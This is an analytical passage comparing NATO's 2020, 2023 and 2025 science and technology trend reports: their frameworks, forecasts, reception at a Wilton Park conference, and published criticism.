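The tables of estimates cover each technology separately. In 2020, Reding and Eaton also discussed what the technologies have in common, how they combine, and the political and social changes around them. They covered these subjects in part of the main chapter and in a short background chapter. In 2025, the STO organised its whole public report around them.

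### Four characteristics, four military trends

Reding and Eaton expected many of the most important military technologies of the next twenty years to share four characteristics:

- **Intelligent**: AI and advanced analysis are built into systems of every kind.
- **Interconnected**: networks link sensors, people, organisations and machines, with new forms of encryption to keep the links trustworthy.
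- **Distributed**: sensing, computing, storage and even manufacturing happen in many places instead of a few large centres.
- **Digital**: the human, physical and information worlds blend. One example is the "digital twin", a computer model that receives data from a real object, often in near real time, so that engineers can experiment on the model.

They then paired the characteristics and derived a military trend from each pair:

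| Pair | Military trend | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent + distributed | Autonomous systems and agents | Machines that make more of their own decisions, and software that advises commanders |
| Interconnected + digital | Battle networks | Forces that depend heavily on their networks, which become targets |
| Interconnected + distributed | Expanding domains | Operations that spread further into space, cyberspace and information |
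| Intelligent + digital | Precision warfare | Cheap precision weapons, often in swarms, that endanger large and costly equipment |

In a battle network, for example, digital data from a sensor in one place can guide a weapon or a commander in another. Forces that fight this way act faster, but they struggle if the network fails. Reding and Eaton therefore expected opponents to attack the network by hacking, disinformation or physical force. They thought such attacks might begin long before open conflict and strike indirectly, at supply, personnel or financial systems. A case in the 2025 edition fits this quite well. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia launched a cyber-attack to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

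The scheme is less rigorous than it looks. Four characteristics make six pairs, but Reding and Eaton used only four of those pairs and didn't explain why they left out "intelligent + interconnected" and "distributed + digital". It is also unclear why a trend should belong to only one pair. A swarm of precision weapons, for example, needs to be interconnected and distributed as well as intelligent and digital. The pairings help readers remember the four trends but do little to explain them.

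### Six combinations of technologies

The 2020 edition is more concrete when it combines named EDTs. Reding and Eaton picked out six combinations as potentially the most disruptive. They thought data, AI and autonomy would have the largest effect on the alliance over the following ten years.

The reasoning is that cheap sensors and autonomous machines produce far more data than people can analyse, but AI can pick out what matters. Commanders or autonomous systems can then act on the results, ideally before the opponent has understood the situation. Reding and Eaton called this a "decision advantage". It also depends on more ordinary technologies, including better batteries and fast mobile networks.

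The 2023 survey gives a rough check on that ten-year estimate. Respondents expected networked sensors, AI applications and enhanced autonomous systems to mature in 2025–2030, which agrees with the estimate. But they expected data applications and decision-making to mature later, in 2030–2035. If they were right, armed forces will have the individual technologies some years before they can get the full benefit of combining them.

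Two of the other combinations use data and AI, one to help scientists design drugs and organisms and the other to help them design new materials. Another combines data with quantum technology for faster computing and more sensitive sensors. The last two concern space. One covers quantum sensors and secure communications on satellites, and the other covers heat-resistant materials for spacecraft and hypersonic vehicles. Data appears in four of the six combinations and AI in three.

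None of the combinations has a table of ratings, and their dates are imprecise. Reding and Eaton estimated 15–20 years for the combination of data and quantum technology, but said some of the disruptive effects might come after 2040, outside their forecast period. The passage on biotechnology also wrongly gives the duration of the original Human Genome Project as ten months, when the project ran from 1990 to 2003.

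Each technology appendix in Volume 2 of the 2023 report has a part on links with the other EDTs, but there is no separate chapter on combinations. This approach covers more links, but readers have to work out from ten appendices which ones matter most.

### The background chapter of 2020

Reding and Eaton gave about a dozen pages to the forces behind technological change, starting with funding. The United States' share of the world's research and development fell from 69% in the 1960s to 28% by 2016, while China's spending rose substantially. Commercial and social needs, rather than defence, increasingly drove new technology, although governments still paid for most of the underlying science.

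The chapter then covered the places where NATO might have to operate: space, the "infosphere" of networks and media, the Arctic, and cities. A section on culture, ethics and law warned that allies' differing rules would affect which technologies they could use together. Another, on the environment, cited a projection that land now home to more than 150 million people would lie below the high-tide mark by 2050.

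The 2020 edition's list of miscellaneous drivers, which included personalised training and automated logistics, ended with one sentence on pandemics. The edition came out in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

### What was new in 2023

According to Reding and colleagues, Volume 1 of the 2023 report discusses how technology and geopolitical and social trends affect each other. The introduction to Volume 2 lists changes since 2020, including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, climate disruption, inflation, the rise of potential nuclear powers, tension in the Asia-Pacific and "techno-authoritarianism", meaning governments' use of technology to watch and control people.

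Few of these subjects were new. The 2020 edition had covered climate change and, briefly, pandemics. It had also described techno-authoritarianism, though not by that name, in governments that used national firewalls and "social metrics" to restrain dissent. By 2023, however, some of the risks had materialized. At the launch, according to NATO, Mircea Geoană used the war in Ukraine as his example of how new technologies change the way wars are fought and won.

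Competition with China also comes up throughout the AI appendix. Reding and colleagues worried that Chinese technical standards would spread around the world inside AI products. They cited a comparison of AI competition to the spread of nuclear weapons, and the opposing view that AI competition is not a "security dilemma", in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. They didn't choose between these views, but wanted governments to agree on criteria for responsible military use in either case.

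The 2023 edition kept the four characteristics but renamed "distributed" as "decentralised". The change is minor, since the 2020 definition of "distributed" began with "decentralised". Reding and colleagues wrote that the four aligned well with three themes in Gartner's 2022 review of emerging technologies: immersive experiences, AI automation and better ways for technologists to deliver their work. This is weak support, because words as broad as "digital" and "intelligent" would fit almost any list of new technologies.

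The 2023 edition also seems to keep the four military trends of 2020. The defence analyst Julian Lindley-French (2023) summarised the report in *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* within days of its launch. He wrote that military capabilities will become more autonomous, networked, multi-domain and precise, which matches the 2020 trends one for one. He also stressed that commercial companies would develop much of the technology first, and that NATO's adversaries, above all China, were pursuing it too.

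He opened with the 2023 report's statement that major disruption of military capabilities is either under way or due within five to ten years. As with the AI winter, the 2023 report reused an interval from the 2020 edition but counted it from a later date.

### The subtitle

The 2023 report is subtitled *Across the Physical, Biological, and Information Domains*. Here "domain" means a broad field of science, whereas NATO normally uses the word for the places where it operates: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

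Volume 2 sorts the STO's ten research priorities into almost the same three fields. Weapons, vehicles and energy are physical, while sensor data, communications and AI count as information. The third field is called "human", whereas the subtitle uses "biological". The choice of "biological" probably reflects the growing interest in biotechnology and human enhancement, but it fits the STO's own work less well. One of the two "human" priorities is medicine and performance, and the other is cultural, social and organisational behaviour, which is not normally considered biology.

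"Across" draws on an argument in the 2020 edition that technologies are most disruptive where these fields meet. A brain implant that controls a drone, for example, combines living tissue, a physical device and software.

### How people used the 2023 report

Lindley-French called the report "excellent", but he was not a disinterested reviewer. He was directing a conference that NATO's chief scientist supported, and he advertised for sponsors in the same essay. Much of the essay consists of his own proposals, not STO findings, such as a heavy mobile force for NATO and an audit of defence industry. His last proposal, that the alliance must not let new technologies distract it from educating and training its people, is a useful corrective to the exercise.

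The conference, on future war, strategy and technology, took place in October 2023. Wilton Park's *WP3219 Final Report* (2023) describes it as "specifically designed to complement" the work of the chief scientist's team and the Trends report in particular. The conference's subjects included AI, attacks on machine learning, synthetic biology, quantum computing and nuclear weapons.

According to Wilton Park, members of one working group generally thought NATO should concentrate on selected EDTs. They supported its practice of starting with technologies that many combinations share, such as AI, big data, autonomy and space. They also wanted NATO to prioritise EDTs that were already mature or likely to be by 2035, so that allies could include them in the next two rounds of NATO's defence planning.

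Applying the 2035 test to the focus areas in the 2023 survey would not narrow the field much, since only six would fail. But it would exclude most of the areas rated most important, because those six include four of the five rated "revolutionary", among them advanced AI and cognitive enhancement. The group's preference for technologies that combine well is more helpful, and would at least restore advanced AI to the list.

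According to Wilton Park, other working groups recommended choosing technologies by the defence problems they would solve, buying them faster, and fully funding NATO's new innovation bodies. These recommendations don't depend on any particular estimate in the Trends report. The conference is good evidence that people around NATO took the report seriously, but it doesn't show that any ally changed a budget or a programme because of it.

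### The 2025 edition turns the order around

On 9 April 2025, NATO announced the STO's next edition. Its public volume has no chapter or appendix for each technology. The NATO Science & Technology Organization organised it instead by six "macro trends", broad changes that link technology with politics, economics and society. Most of them have a clear ancestor in 2020:

| Macro trend | What the STO expects | Where the subject was in 2020 |
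|---|---|---|
| Evolving competition areas | Rivalry spreads further into space, cyberspace, information and the Arctic, often through attacks too limited to start a war | Background chapter, under places where NATO might operate |
| Race for AI and quantum superiority | Competition speeds up, and skilled people become one of the main things countries compete for | Two technology headings, and a note on "human capital" |
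| Biotechnology revolution | Synthetic biology, the design of new or altered living systems, brings large medical benefits and enormous risks of misuse | A technology heading |
| Resource divide | Climate change limits access to resources that innovation needs, and tension grows between countries that recover easily from shocks and those that cannot | Background chapter, under the environment |
| Fragmenting public trust | AI-generated falsehoods further weaken trust in science, institutions and governments | Background chapter, in a passage on disinformation |
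| Technology integration and dependencies | Unequal technology and differing rules make it harder for allies to fight together, while armed forces rely more on private companies | Scattered remarks on interoperability and commercial research |

Four further issues cut across all six trends: climate change, challenges to the rules-based international order, global partnerships, and the growing role of the private sector. Pandemics, one of the prominent reasons for the 2023 update, are neither a macro trend nor a cross-cutting issue.

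Space illustrates the new approach. The 2023 report gave it its own appendix and table of estimates, while the 2025 report covers it under competition between states. The 2025 report discusses crowded orbits, anti-satellite weapons, the lack of international agreement on how to behave in space, and how a collision or a misread manoeuvre might escalate. A minister may well find this more useful than a TRL, but an engineer who wants to know when a particular sensor will be ready will not.

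The STO wrote the 2025 edition mainly for senior leaders, and each macro trend includes a section on the choices they face. But the move to wider themes made the forecasts harder to check. Readers can check in 2030 whether energy storage has matured, but it is much less clear what evidence would contradict the judgement that interoperability will become "more critical than ever".

The STO still tried to put dates on the trends. A chart shows how respondents rated each trend's impact on NATO, from 0 to 10, and when between 2025 and 2045 they expected it to reach "full maturity". A maturity date makes sense for a battery or an antenna, but very little sense for "fragmenting public trust", which has no finished state. Earlier editions measured impact in percentage gains, so readers can't compare the ratings to see whether expectations rose or fell.

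Publications outside NATO covered or reprinted the 2025 edition. *Race for AI, quantum to shape future of science and tech* (Şanlı, 2025), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, presented the race for AI and quantum technology as decisive, although it is only one of the six trends. *Technology as the new battlefield*, from the Czech defence outlet CZ Defence, gave more space to the wider argument that science, data and resources will decide who holds military superiority. In 2026, the journal *Romanian Military Thinking* reprinted the edition's text.

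### NATO's list after 2023

The list of EDTs kept changing separately from the Trends reports. By April 2025, according to Wilton Park, it had dropped data and added next-generation communications networks, as well as the two technologies from the Madrid summit. The resulting nine technologies do not include electronics and electromagnetics, a heading the STO itself added in 2023.

When NATO removed data and added networks, it in effect kept one of the less mature parts of the data heading used in the 2023 survey. The change is consistent with that survey, in which respondents considered data storage almost mature and "innovative networks" several years behind.

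Data is mature enough to stop calling it "emerging", but it can still count as "disruptive", which in the 2020 definitions depends on a technology's consequences. The 2025 edition treats access to large amounts of good data as essential for progress in AI and quantum technology. A planner who reads only the current list could easily miss how much its entries depend on data, which is no longer listed.

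### Criticism of the 2025 edition

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that the 2025 edition is technologically deterministic and technocratic, has an opaque method, engages too little with ethics, and neglects disruptive new paradigms. Some of these criticisms fit the 2023 report better than the 2025 edition.

In the 2025 public volume, the methodology shares a single page with the list of contributors. The 2023 report has an 18-page chapter on method, plus 30 pages on the survey and STEAM. It leaves some important questions open, but gives readers enough detail to notice them.

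Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. The label seems too strong for the 2025 edition, in which the STO repeatedly writes that politics and technology shape each other and sets out choices for leaders. It fits the 2023 survey better, because respondents could estimate when each technology would mature but could not answer "never". The accompanying text does explain that a technology can stall at any stage because of cost, ethics, policy or physical limits.

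The 2020 edition is, in places, the most deterministic of the three. It quotes the strategists Stefan Possony and Jerry Pournelle, who compared technology to a stream that nobody can dam, and concludes that there is "little choice but to adapt". But it also quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who argued that what matters is how well armed forces fit a technology into their way of fighting.

The criticism that the outlook is technocratic fits the 2023 edition fairly well, because the defence researchers who answered its survey were better placed to judge whether a device would work than how a society would respond to it. The 2025 edition partly addresses this by making public trust one of its main subjects. The 2023 AI appendix omits large language models, which is a very clear example of a neglected paradigm.

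The 2023 report's best opportunity to do more was in ethics. When the STO asked its specialist panels which technologies they considered emerging and disruptive, three named ethical, legal and social questions. The panel on human factors and medicine named nothing else. The AI appendix does discuss responsible use, and Geoană stressed it at the launch. But the template for the ten technology appendices has a part for interoperability and none for ethics, so ethics had no guaranteed place even in the appendix on human enhancement.
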